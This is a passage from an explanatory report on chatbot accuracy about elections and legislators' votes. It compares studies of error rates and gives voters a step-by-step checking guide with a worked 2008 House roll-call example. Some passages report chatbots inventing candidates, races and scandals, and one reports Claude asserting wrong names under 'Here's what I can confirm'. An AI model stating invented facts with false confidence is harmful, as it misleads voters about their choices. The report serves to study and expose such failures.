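When given no evidence, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen nearly always acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. When they did, Claude gave the party's real position 93% of the time and Qwen 79%. With vague evidence, the three models pointed out its limits in only 61% of cases and added unsupported claims in 24%. When two passages conflicted, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position in the first one, although this didn't happen in the Dutch test. Claude mentioned both positions but didn't fully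 describe either.

The high score for an opposing party's position under the wrong name is only limited reassurance, because a model passed by repeating what it had been given. Repeating a page helps when the model's memory is out of date and the page is right, but it passes the error on to the voter when the page is wrong, as myvotega.com was.

Polistemics tests parties, not individual politicians, and it doesn't cover votes. Models probably know much more about a national party than about a backbencher. For two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Dutch BBB, the models tended to merge conflicting passages into a single position instead of pointing out the conflict. Peters and colleagues think weak prior knowledge may be the reason. If so, answers about little-known legislators could have the same problem. No human checked the scoring models' verdicts, so differences between the conditions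 are more informative than the exact percentages.

Models can also add false details even when their source is clear. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, gave four models a question about each of 21,727 US political news articles and told them to answer only from the article. The share of sentences that contradicted the article or had no support in it ranged from 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 21.3% for DeepSeek 7B. These are small, older models, and the software that checked the sentences is about 90% accurate, so some of the errors it flagged may be false alarms.

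### Links that don't support the answer

Links let a voter compare an answer with its sources, provided the linked pages contain the same information. The New York Times commissioned the AI start-up Oumi to test this for AI Overviews, the AI summaries above Google's search results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches twice, once with an older Google model generating the summaries and once with a newer one. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and the third follows from them.

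| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct answers that the links didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

The summaries became more accurate but harder to check. The standard for support is strict, since a single extra detail can be enough for a rating of "not fully supported." A correct statement about a member's vote would also fail if the link led only to the member's home page, because a voter couldn't use that page to confirm the answer.

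Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the answers were correct, but for the more striking result, whether the links supported the answers, it relied on its own model, HallOumi++. Google said the study had "serious holes". The study used difficult factual questions from a set that OpenAI had built, so the percentages may not apply to questions about politicians.

Some of the sources were also poor. Among the 5,380 sources Google cited, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. Facebook appeared in 7% of the incorrect answers and 5% of the correct ones, a difference too small to show that Facebook caused the errors.

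### Links, refusals and supplied data

Developers have tried sending voters to official websites. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, Anthropic said it didn't train its model often enough to provide real-time election information, so it would offer users a link to TurboVote. The 2026 version is a banner that appears when users ask about registration, polling places, election dates or what is on the ballot.

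Such links help only if they appear and voters follow them. ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time, according to *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots usually told voters to check their guides, but often put this advice below hundreds of words of partly wrong information.

A chatbot that refuses to answer avoids making false statements but also withholds accurate information. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found in June that Google's ordinary search still omitted AI content for election queries, while Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered them. A voter could get around the refusal by switching between these products. Amazon stopped Alexa from making voter guides after the Post reported its errors to the company.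 Bernard also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic treat some refusals to discuss politics as a sign of bias, which gives them a reason to make their models answer.

The newest measure is to supply the chatbot with data that people have checked. Democracy Works collects information from state and local election offices, and the three leading developers now use its data: OpenAI (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026), Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results*, 2026) and Google (Richardson, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, 2026).

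| Developer | Status in autumn 2026 | Voting procedures | Election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Live by 20 October | Registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements | Live counts from the Associated Press |
| Anthropic | Announced on 14 October for later that month | Where to vote and what identification to bring, by state | Latest official tally |
| Google | Rolling out in September | Polling locations, registration deadlines and other official data | Live results from the Associated Press |

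None of these announcements mentions how legislators voted, and the "vote counts" are election results. Democracy Works (2026) says its data includes voting locations, ballot information, registration support and identification rules for elections in places with more than 5,000 people. The ballot information could help chatbots avoid leaving out candidates, and Anthropic reported in 2024 that TurboVote had added the names of everyone running in federal and state elections. But a chatbot with all this data would still have to search the web or rely on memory to say how a member voted on a bill.

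It is too early to tell how much the data helps, even for voting procedures. Schaul and Duncan write that the partnerships did not prevent significant errors, but the Post may have collected some answers before the new data was in use. The same may be true of a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

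VoteMate, a nonprofit's AI assistant, is a smaller project that comes closer to covering voting records. It combines ballot data from Democracy Works with information from Ballotpedia and Congress.gov, the official website for federal legislation. Congress.gov covers only the US Congress, so the assistant would need another source for votes in state legislatures. Researchers plan to compare VoteMate's accuracy with that of leading models, according to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*.

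## How often chatbots are wrong about candidates

Before the US midterms of November 2026, researchers and journalists repeatedly tested chatbots on election questions. They found error rates from 0% to more than a third, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they asked and what they counted as an error.

### Voter guides for addresses across the United States

In October 2026, the Washington Post published a county-by-county test of six chatbots. Schaul and Duncan analysed more than 3,000 voter guides, each meant to list the races and candidates for one address. The United States has just over 3,100 counties, so they probably analysed about one guide per county, or some 500 per chatbot.

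Every voter had a House race on the ballot, so a complete guide had to identify the congressional district. The chatbot named no district in 48% of guides. When it did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time and told voters about candidates they couldn't vote for. Overall, about 41% of guides named the right district and about 11% named the wrong one.

The same results can yield very different error rates, depending on how errors are counted. The wrong district appeared in 11% of all guides and 22% of the guides that named a district, while 59% of all guides failed to give the right one. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported that chatbots got basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent", a figure that counts guides with no district as wrong answers.

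Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ did worst, giving the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but only because they usually gave no district. Omitting the district is safer than giving a wrong one, but it isn't the same as abstaining, because a voter may not notice the omission in a long guide.

Google AI Mode assigned one address in Maryland's 4th district to the 5th. It also listed Representative Steny Hoyer, a Democrat, as facing an unnamed Republican challenger. Hoyer had announced his retirement nine months earlier, in January, and the race was between Chris Chaffee, a Republican, and Adrian Boafo, a Democrat. The answer would therefore have been wrong even for a voter in the 5th district. Google told the Post that its systems automatically check AI Mode's election answers against trusted data, but the check missed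 Hoyer's retirement.

ChatGPT invented a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026 because it elected its two senators to six-year terms in 2022 and 2024. For an address in Wyoming, Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for US Senate. Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

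The Post's percentages don't show how many voters would get a wrong answer, because counties differ enormously in population. Many small counties lie entirely within one district, which makes them easier, while large urban counties often contain parts of several. If each county counted equally, the error rate for voters could well be higher.

None of the companies disputed these figures in the replies the Post reported. Microsoft was looking into the results for its Copilot chatbot. Anthropic cited its safety testing and its partnership with Democracy Works. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT shows its sources so people can judge them. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, didn't respond.

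A repeat of the test would probably give different results, because Amazon has paused Alexa's voter guides and ChatGPT appears to have changed how it handles such requests. The Post has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. His ownership doesn't seem to have protected Amazon, whose assistant was one of the two worst performers.

### Lists that leave candidates out

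In September and October 2025, States United researchers asked Google AI and ChatGPT how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were in six states. They found errors in about 15 of Google's 216 answers (6.9%) and about 23 of ChatGPT's 281 (8.2%). In a second round in three states in January and February 2026, they asked a wider set of questions, including who was running for governor, attorney general and secretary of state. They found no false statements in the 402 answers they collected.

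The fall to 0% may partly reflect real improvement, but the two rounds covered different questions and states. Google also changed its product during the second round. From about 2 February, it often answered election queries with nine words of text followed by a plain list of links. At least 79 of the 402 replies took this form, which contains almost nothing that could be false.

A sample with no errors is also consistent with a small error rate. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of answers. Without those 79 replies, the limit is 3/323, or about 0.9%. The rule assumes that the answers are independent, but States United asked the same questions many times, so the real limit is probably somewhat higher.

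ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about governors' races, 35.7% of those about attorneys general and 28.6% of those about secretaries of state. For Google's written summaries, the figures were 44.4%, 42.9% and 42.9%. The samples were small. The percentages and state results are consistent with 16 incomplete lists out of 18 for ChatGPT's answers on governors and 4 out of 9 for Google's. They imply about 35 incomplete lists out of 69 across all three offices and both products. The error rate for candidate questions is therefore either 0% or about 50%, depending on whether omissions count as errors.

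Much of the problem was in Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and every written answer left someone out, compared with 77.8% of answers in Michigan and 44.4% in Pennsylvania. States United blames the changing field of candidates, but Jevin West, an information researcher at the University of Washington, told the Post that who is running doesn't change very fast. Both can be right, because candidate lists were still changing in January but ballots were final by late October. Timing is therefore a poor explanation for the errors the Post found.

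Even in January, a chatbot could have linked to the state's official candidate list and warned that its own might be incomplete. In nearly all the conditions States United tested, no answer about candidates linked directly to a state election site.

When the researchers asked Google AI why it had switched to links, it gave several reasons, including reducing hallucinations and making search more profitable. States United treats this answer as a sign of Google's commercial motives, but it is a chatbot's explanation, not a statement by Google.

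### Invented candidates and scandals in Scotland

For *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), the British think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on individual candidates and voting rules, on a single day before the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May. Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*, gives the date as 27 March and says each service received 75 questions about three real constituencies.

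Factual errors appeared in 34.1% of the responses, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. Robinson reports that 55.6% were entirely accurate, 25.3% partly accurate but with errors, and 8.75% entirely inaccurate. The remaining tenth may have been refusals or replies with nothing to check.

Error rates ranged from 8.97% for Grok to 56.4% for Replika, with Gemini at 21.8% and ChatGPT at 46.2%. If all five services gave the same number of responses, Google AI Overviews must have been wrong about 37% of the time. People use Replika mainly for conversation and company, so it is an unusual choice for looking up a candidate. Without it, the overall error rate would be about 28.5%.

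Replika also produced some of the most striking errors, inventing a candidate and making up an accusation of nepotism against another (Lepper 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*). One response described an expenses scandal that never happened. The test is therefore weaker evidence that the leading chatbots invent candidates and scandals than the 34.1% figure might suggest, although Meta AI and Google's Gemma did invent accusations in the cases described earlier.

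The other services made serious mistakes too. ChatGPT gave an election date that was wrong by more than two months. Some answers told voters they needed identification when they didn't. Another answer, according to Robinson, described a fraud investigation into the Scottish National Party as still open against people who had already been cleared. The investigation was real, but a voter could easily take that answer as describing a current scandal.

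The sample is large enough to separate the best service from the worst, but not to rank them all. The published rates are consistent with 78 responses per service, slightly more than the 75 questions. At that sample size, the margin of error for ChatGPT is about 11 percentage points either way. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between ChatGPT and Replika could be. The test took place on one day, so it can't show whether Grok would have done as well a week later.

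### Other tests in 2026

Forum AI, a company that uses experts to judge AI answers, found a similar error rate in the United States. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also reported that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

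The 90% figure is a poor measure of how often the chatbots made false statements. If every factual error counted as a failure, about 54% of the election answers failed only because of bias or sources. Anchor Change's examples of such failures include a clear partisan lean and a citation to an outlet controlled by a foreign state. Its author, who is one of Forum AI's experts, puts the whole evaluation at more than 12,500 responses, which matches about 3,100 questions for each of four chatbots. Bias and poor sources are reasonable to measure, but people are likely to disagree about them more than about whether a candidate is on the ballot.

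In Brazil, the campaign group Ekō tested Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok before the 2026 elections. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) reports that all four gave false or misleading information and recommended candidates, in breach of electoral law. The summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, gives no error rate, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to answers in English about American or British elections.

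In the study for Innovating for the Public Good, 13.9% of the chatbots' October answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that fewer than half of these, or 5.9% of all the October answers, contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

According to Bot Mutiny, accuracy in that study depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, while Microsoft gave only a general statement.

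McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on the study for NPR and described NPR's own test of five chatbots as advisers. When pushed, four of the five listed candidates to vote for. A recommendation can rest on accurate facts, so this result doesn't belong in an error rate.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined the accuracy of chatbots' answers, the sources behind them and differences between languages. Like the study for Innovating for the Public Good, it mainly shows how chatbots handle voting procedures and can't replace a test on politicians' records.

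### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts the main results in order of date. Forum AI's row and the Post's two rows give the month of publication.

| Test | When and where | What the testers examined | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025, six US states | 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI | False statements about registration and election dates | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
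| States United, second round | January–February 2026, three US states | 402 answers from the same products | False statements about voting and candidates | 0% |
| States United, second round | Same | ChatGPT's answers on who was running for governor | Lists with a declared candidate missing | 88.9% |
| Demos | 27 March 2026, Scotland | Five services, 75 questions each | Responses with a factual error | 34.1% |
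| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | May 2026, United States | Election answers from four chatbots | Answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Schaul and Duncan | October 2026, United States | More than 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots | Guides that named no congressional district | 48% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Same | The guides that named a district | Wrong district | 22% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, in Bot Mutiny | October 2026, United States | Seven chatbots | Outdated or inaccurate answers on voting logistics | 13.9% |

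Progress over time can't explain the range of error rates. ChatGPT's rate was 8.2% in autumn 2025, 0% early in 2026, 46.2% in Scotland about a month later, and about 10% in October. OpenAI surely changed the product over that year, but the tests differed more, since ChatGPT is unlikely to have gone from almost perfect to wrong nearly half the time within weeks.

Some questions are easier to answer because more sources cover them. Thousands of pages give the date of a US general election, and every state publishes its registration rules. Far fewer pages cover a candidate for one Scottish constituency, and many of those may be out of date.

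Longer answers are also more likely to be counted as faulty, because Demos and Forum AI counted a response as faulty if it contained any factual error. Suppose each statement in an answer has a 98% chance of being right, and errors occur independently. An answer with three statements will then contain an error about 6% of the time (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06), and an answer with 20 statements about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Chatbots with the same accuracy per statement can therefore have error rates as different as States United's first figure and Demos's, just because one set of questions calls for longer answers.

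How testers reach the model also matters. They can type questions into the app that voters use or send them through a developer interface (API), which lets other software use the model directly. An API test is easier to automate, but it leaves out the app's instructions, and the model often can't search the web unless the tester turns search on.

Companies often object to results obtained through developer interfaces (APIs). When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims about news events, OpenAI replied that using the API did not reproduce the normal ChatGPT experience. Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel that few people use. The objection is fair if the test is meant to describe ChatGPT or the Gemini app, but weaker for the many other products that developers build through the same interfaces, which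 voters may also use.

Meta made a similar objection to an earlier test. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in that 2024 test, expert testers working with the news site Proof News rated about half of the models' answers to voting questions as inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 replied that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States. Those models are now long out of date, so the result mainly shows how unreliable they were.

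Companies may also correct errors once they hear about them. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and campaign group, tested this during three German state elections in September 2024. It developed 817 prompts on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions, for Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and two OpenAI models. The researchers told the companies their findings on the 1 September elections, then checked whether the answers changed for the 22 September election. Only Microsoft's answers changed. A published error rate can therefore go out of date within three weeks if the company acts on the findings.

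A single answer may not be typical of what other voters receive. Adam Berinsky and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how chatbots' election answers vary between users. They told the New York Times that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy because they were still developing ways to analyse the data (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). Results from a test that asks each question only once, on one day, call for even more caution.

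### No separate figures for names or votes

None of these tests seems to publish a separate rate for name confusion or errors about voting records. States United covered neither subject, because it asked who was running but not what any candidate had done in office. The Post's main figures concern districts, which affect which politician a voter reads about but not whether the description of that politician is right.

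In the closest example from Demos, Gemini misstated a candidate's position on the Scottish Assisted Dying Bill, as Lepper reports. If the candidate was already a member of the Scottish Parliament, the answer may have contradicted a recorded vote. If not, the error was about an opinion. A single rate for factual errors counts both kinds of error the same way as a wrong election date.

Claude's answer about Wyoming is also easy to misclassify. It attached real names to the wrong office, but nothing suggests that it confused Meier or Cordova with someone of the same name.

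The overall rates, 34.1% from Scotland and 22% from the Post, don't show whether chatbots do better or worse on votes than on candidate lists. They might do better because a recorded vote doesn't change and a guess based on party is usually right, or worse because a vote on a minor bill appears in few places.

### Do chatbots leave voters better informed?

An error rate also doesn't show whether a voter would have done better without the chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues tested this in randomised experiments in the United Kingdom (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). Participants researched political issues by either talking to a chatbot or searching the internet. Both groups gained about the same amount of political knowledge, believing more true statements and fewer false ones than before.

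This is good evidence that chatbots don't generally misinform the people who use them. The researchers assigned people to a method at random, so the result can't simply reflect the kind of person who chooses a chatbot. They also measured what people learned, whereas the accuracy tests measure only what the chatbot wrote. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body behind the study, says there had been little empirical evidence on the question.

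Chatbots should be compared with internet search, which also returns errors, and people can misread accurate pages. In the team's survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 election, 29% had used internet search for political information in the previous four weeks, and 9% had used chatbots. For most people, then, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is search rather than a perfect official record. The Post didn't test how often voters find the right district when they search for it themselves, so its 22% figure can't show that chatbots are worse.

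NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On average, chatbots correctly debunked false stories from foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time. The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield said that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic". A failure rate of about a quarter would look poor in the table above, but many people may do worse alone.

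Luettgau and colleagues' result doesn't carry over easily to a question about one legislator's vote. Their study used only a few models and covered political issues that many web pages discuss, in one country around one election. A backbencher's vote on an amendment is a much harder subject for a chatbot, while a voter who searches for it may find the legislature's own voting list.

Even when a chatbot makes voters better informed on average, it can also mislead some who already knew the right answer. Suppose that 40 out of 100 voters know how their representative voted, and all 100 then ask a chatbot that is right 75% of the time and believe its answer. Afterwards, 75 are right. But if the chatbot's errors are unrelated to what people knew before, 10 of the 40 who were right at the start are now wrong.

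## How a voter can check an answer

A voter needs to check only the statements in an answer that could change her vote. The first five steps below are for checking claims about a candidate's voting record, and the sixth is for any answer that names candidates.

1. Identify the person by full name, office, state or district, and years in office. Several politicians may share a name, and a vote from outside someone's years in office can't be theirs.
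2. Split the answer into single claims. "She voted against the bill because it cut school funding" contains three: how she voted, what the bill did and why she opposed it. The roll call can confirm only the vote. The bill's text can confirm the cut, and her reason has to come from something she said or wrote.
3. Ask the chatbot for the chamber, date and roll-call number of each vote. It may invent these too, but a false number will lead to a different vote or to none. Nobody could have found a division number for Justin Madders's supposed vote on digital ID, because there was no division.
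4. Open the official record and read the exact question. The vote may have been on an amendment or on the timetable for debate, not on the bill itself.
5. Confirm that the bill number belongs to the right Congress or parliamentary session, since the numbers start again. Also check what the bill contained on that date, because legislators sometimes replace a bill's text and keep its number.
6. Check who is on the ballot with the state or local election office or, in Britain, the local council. A sample ballot for the voter's own address is best, because it also settles which district she lives in.

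### A worked example: the bank rescue of 2008

In autumn 2008, the US House voted twice on a plan to spend up to $700 billion on rescuing the financial system. The two congressmen named Mike Rogers took opposite sides both times.

Suppose a Michigan voter asks how Mike Rogers voted on the bank bailout, and a chatbot gives this invented answer: "Mike Rogers voted for the bailout, H.R. 1424, which the House passed on 5 March 2008." She means the Rogers who represented Michigan from 2001 to 2015, so he was in office at the time. She now has to check the bill number, the date and the vote.

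The House did pass H.R. 1424 on 5 March 2008, but a notice Nancy Pelosi's office published that day, *House Passes Paul Wellstone Mental Health and Addiction Equity Act* (2008), describes a bill about insurance cover for mental illness. According to Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted*, the March version contained no economic package, which came with a later Senate vote and House vote 681. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 110th Congress* (2008) dates the Senate vote to 1 October, so the House vote she needs must have come after that.

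A voter can find the vote on the 2008 bank rescue in the records of the House Clerk, who keeps the chamber's voting lists. The Clerk's *U.S. House of Representatives Roll Call Votes* (2008) has two entries for H.R. 1424 on 3 October. Roll call 680 only approved the terms for considering the Senate's amendments. Roll call 681 was "On Motion to Concur in Senate Amendments", so a yes vote meant accepting the Senate's version, which included the bank rescue.

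The full list of names also appears in the Congressional Record (2008), the official report of proceedings in Congress. It lists "Rogers (AL)" and "Rogers (KY)" among the yeas and "Rogers (MI)" among the nays. The chatbot gave the right bill number, but it gave the date of an earlier vote on a different text and got the Michigan congressman's vote backwards.

The House had rejected a first version of the plan four days earlier, in roll call 674, which the Congressional Record for 29 September also prints in full. The party totals in the table come from ProPublica's *House Vote 674* and *House Vote 681*.

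| | 29 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll call | 674 | 681 |
| Bill number | H.R. 3997 | H.R. 1424 |
| Question | Accept the Senate's amendment, with a further amendment | Accept the Senate's amendments |
| Result | Rejected, 205 to 228 | Agreed, 263 to 171 |
| Republicans | 65 for, 133 against | 91 for, 108 against |
| Mike Rogers of Alabama | For | For |
| Hal Rogers of Kentucky | For | For |
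| Mike Rogers of Michigan | Against | Against |

A good answer would be "Mike Rogers of Michigan voted against the bank rescue on 29 September 2008 (roll call 674) and again on 3 October (roll call 681)," which anyone can check by looking up the two roll calls.

Knowing that Rogers was a Republican would have helped very little. A guess that every Republican opposed the plan on 3 October would have been right for only 54% of the Republicans who voted. It would have been right for the Michigan Rogers and wrong for the other two.

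Roll call 674 can also mislead someone who has found the right man and the right vote, because House leaders used an unrelated tax bill, H.R. 3997, to carry the bank rescue plan. Voteview's entry in its database of votes in Congress, *110th Congress > House > Vote 1849*, gives the bill's title and summary, which describe tax relief for members of the armed forces, volunteer firefighters and Peace Corps volunteers but don't mention a bank rescue. A chatbot that relied on the title could report that Rogers voted against tax relief for soldiers and cite a genuine roll call as proof. The quickest way to catch this error is to read the speeches printed just before the vote in the Congressional Record, which are about Wall Street and the $700 billion.

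Voteview lists this vote as number 1849, while the Clerk lists it as 674. A voter who looks up one site's number on the other may find the wrong vote, so she should also check the date.

Even a congressman's official website can mislead a voter. In January 2009, a House web address beginning with "mikerogers" held the *News Releases* page of Mike Rogers of Michigan. The same address now holds the *News List* of Mike Rogers of Alabama, which includes press releases from his own swearing-in in January 2009. An old link about one man can therefore lead to a plausible page about the other.

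Short extracts can also leave it unclear which politician a name refers to. Vote Smart's *Aiding Those Facing Foreclosure Act* contains the line "Mike Rogers voted Nay (Passage) on this Legislation." A chatbot that received only that line couldn't determine which Mike Rogers cast the vote.

### Where to look

An official voting list is the best evidence of how a legislator voted, but other sites are often better for finding the vote or understanding it.

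| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| House Clerk | Each member's vote since 1990, with the question and party totals | An explanation of what the vote meant |
| Senate website | Each senator's vote since 1989, with the question and result | Plain-language descriptions of many votes |
| Congress.gov | Bill texts, summaries, sponsors and stages, and searchable House votes from 2017 | Searchable House votes from before 2017, as of June 2026 |
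| State legislature sites | Official bills and votes for that state | A common format; some votes appear only in the chamber's journal |
| GovTrack | Votes in Congress, including historical ones, in a form that is easier to search | Official status, and votes in state legislatures |
| Vote Smart | Explanations of selected votes, with notes on how a bill changed | A complete list of votes |
| Ballotpedia | Candidates, offices and past elections | A complete voting record, and some local races |
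| TheyWorkForYou | Votes in the UK Parliament, the Scottish Parliament and the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament) | Summaries by policy for anyone except MPs |

Congress.gov is the obvious place to start, but it had no searchable list of House votes until August 2025. The Library of Congress, which runs the site, began the list with votes from 2023 (Library of Congress, *Congress.gov Enhancements for August of 2025*). By June 2026 the list went back to 2017 (Library of Congress, *Congress.gov Enhancements for June of 2026*), so it covers the 2017 tax bill but not the bank rescue.

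For older votes, the Clerk of the House's site is better. Its page for *Roll Call 8* (2008), for example, gives the question, the result and the totals for each party, then a table with every member's party, state and vote. The site was still running in August 2026, and its *Find Your Representative* page links to roll-call votes and member profiles.

State legislators' votes are harder to check because each state publishes them differently. The usual way is to find the bill's page for the right session and read its history, which should give the date of each vote. If the page doesn't name who voted each way, the chamber's journal for that day may. The clerk's office can confirm by phone or email whether a list of names exists.

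In Britain, votes usually appear on TheyWorkForYou by about 9 a.m. the next day. A voter can open her MP's page and look under "recent votes". The "voting record" tab covers only votes that belong to one of the site's policies. For an older vote, she can search by date and add a keyword or the name of someone who spoke in the debate. If she finds no recorded vote, a search for "question put and agreed to" may show that the Commons decided the matter without one.

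British voters may also need to search for a measure under more than one name. TheyWorkForYou gives the example of a cut in housing benefit for tenants with spare bedrooms, which opponents called the "bedroom tax" and supporters described in terms of "under occupancy". The site usually uses the Commons staff's description of a vote, but rewrites the descriptions of some of the more significant votes in plain English.

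### Candidates with no voting record

If a chatbot reports a legislative vote by a candidate who has never served in a legislature, the vote is either invented or someone else's. In Michigan's 2026 Senate race, for example, Mike Rogers had 14 years of votes in the US House, while Abdul El-Sayed had led public health departments but never served in a legislature.

A voter can first check whether the candidate has served on a local body such as a city council, county board or school board. These bodies also vote, and their minutes may record who voted which way. A candidate whose current office doesn't involve voting on bills may also have done so in an earlier one. Brad Raffensperger, for example, served in the Georgia House before he became the state's secretary of state.

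If a candidate really has no voting record, the best evidence of their positions is what they have said on a campaign website, in a recorded debate or in answers to a questionnaire. Vote Smart and Ballotpedia send candidates questionnaires, though many candidates don't reply. Campaign finance reports show who has given money to the campaign, and local news may describe the candidate's earlier work.

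A campaign promise is not equivalent to a vote, because a legislator who votes against a tax may have to defy her party, while a candidate can easily promise to oppose one. A chatbot that compares an incumbent with a newcomer should make clear that it is comparing votes with promises, and a voter can ask it to list the two separately.

### Checks that prove little

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is the easiest check, but one of the weakest. Unless the chatbot searches again, it has no new evidence, and it may repeat a false answer or withdraw a true one, as GPT-3.5 did with Walt Disney's date of birth.

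Asking again in a new chat is a little better. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong and the voter knows she has to look it up. But if they agree, they may share the same error. A model with a 90% chance of reporting the wrong vote will report it in every one of three separate chats 73% of the time.

Asking again a few days later doesn't reliably help either. Starting in February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false online claims just before publishing its articles on those claims, then asked again afterwards. Some answers improved, often because the chatbot had found the new article, but others stayed wrong. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor. Fact-checkers never write about most politicians' votes, so later answers about those votes are less likely to improve.

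A second chatbot is useful mainly when it disagrees with the first. Full Fact found three fake images, including one of an aeroplane window, that were each accepted as real by Grok, ChatGPT and at least one Gemini model. Those questions were about images and breaking news, which are harder to check than a vote. But two chatbots can also agree on a false answer about Congress because they use the same pages, as happened with the postponed House hearing.

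Citations help only if the voter opens them. In Full Fact's test, one Gemini model's answer included the claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with links to fake news articles as evidence. A genuine page may still be partisan. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told CyberScoop that campaigns are now thinking about how to format their material so that AI models will use it. A chatbot may therefore cite a rival's campaign page that says a candidate "voted against veterans" but doesn't show what the vote was about, so the voter should trace the claim back to the roll call.

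### Do warnings make people check?

Chatbots commonly warn users that they can make mistakes, but there seems to be no direct evidence on whether these warnings lead voters to check an answer about a candidate. The Washington Post's test examined the advice in the voter guides but did not measure whether anyone followed it.

A general warning at the bottom of the page probably helps little, because it appears with correct and incorrect answers alike and doesn't show a voter which of 20 statements to look up. A note beside the claim, such as "I inferred this vote from her party", would be much more useful. A link to the exact roll call would also save the voter most of the work of checking. Researchers could test whether either one makes people more likely to open the official record than the general warning does.

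### What a chatbot is good for

A chatbot can still save a voter time as she checks an answer. It can suggest the official title of a bill she knows only by a nickname, or the likely date of a vote. A wrong title or date does little harm, because she will see the mistake when she opens the record. The chatbot can also explain what "concur in Senate amendments" means, or draft a message asking a clerk's office where to find the list of names.

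A chatbot is more reliable when the voter supplies the text, since models in the Polistemics test did better with clear evidence than without any. She can paste in a section of a bill and ask what it would change, or a roll call and ask for every entry under "Rogers". Models sometimes add details that aren't in the text, so she should ask for the exact words behind each point and search for them in the original.

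A voter who asks a chatbot to summarize a long bill should give it the version from the vote she is checking. If she pasted in H.R. 1424 as the House passed it in March 2008, even a perfect summary would describe insurance for mental illness and leave out the bank rescue, which Congress added later.

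## How researchers can test chatbots on politicians' records

A voter can check one answer against the official record, but measuring how often chatbots confuse politicians who share a name would take a test with hundreds of questions. The test has to separate the effect of a shared name from the errors a chatbot would make about any little-known legislator.

### Choosing pairs of legislators

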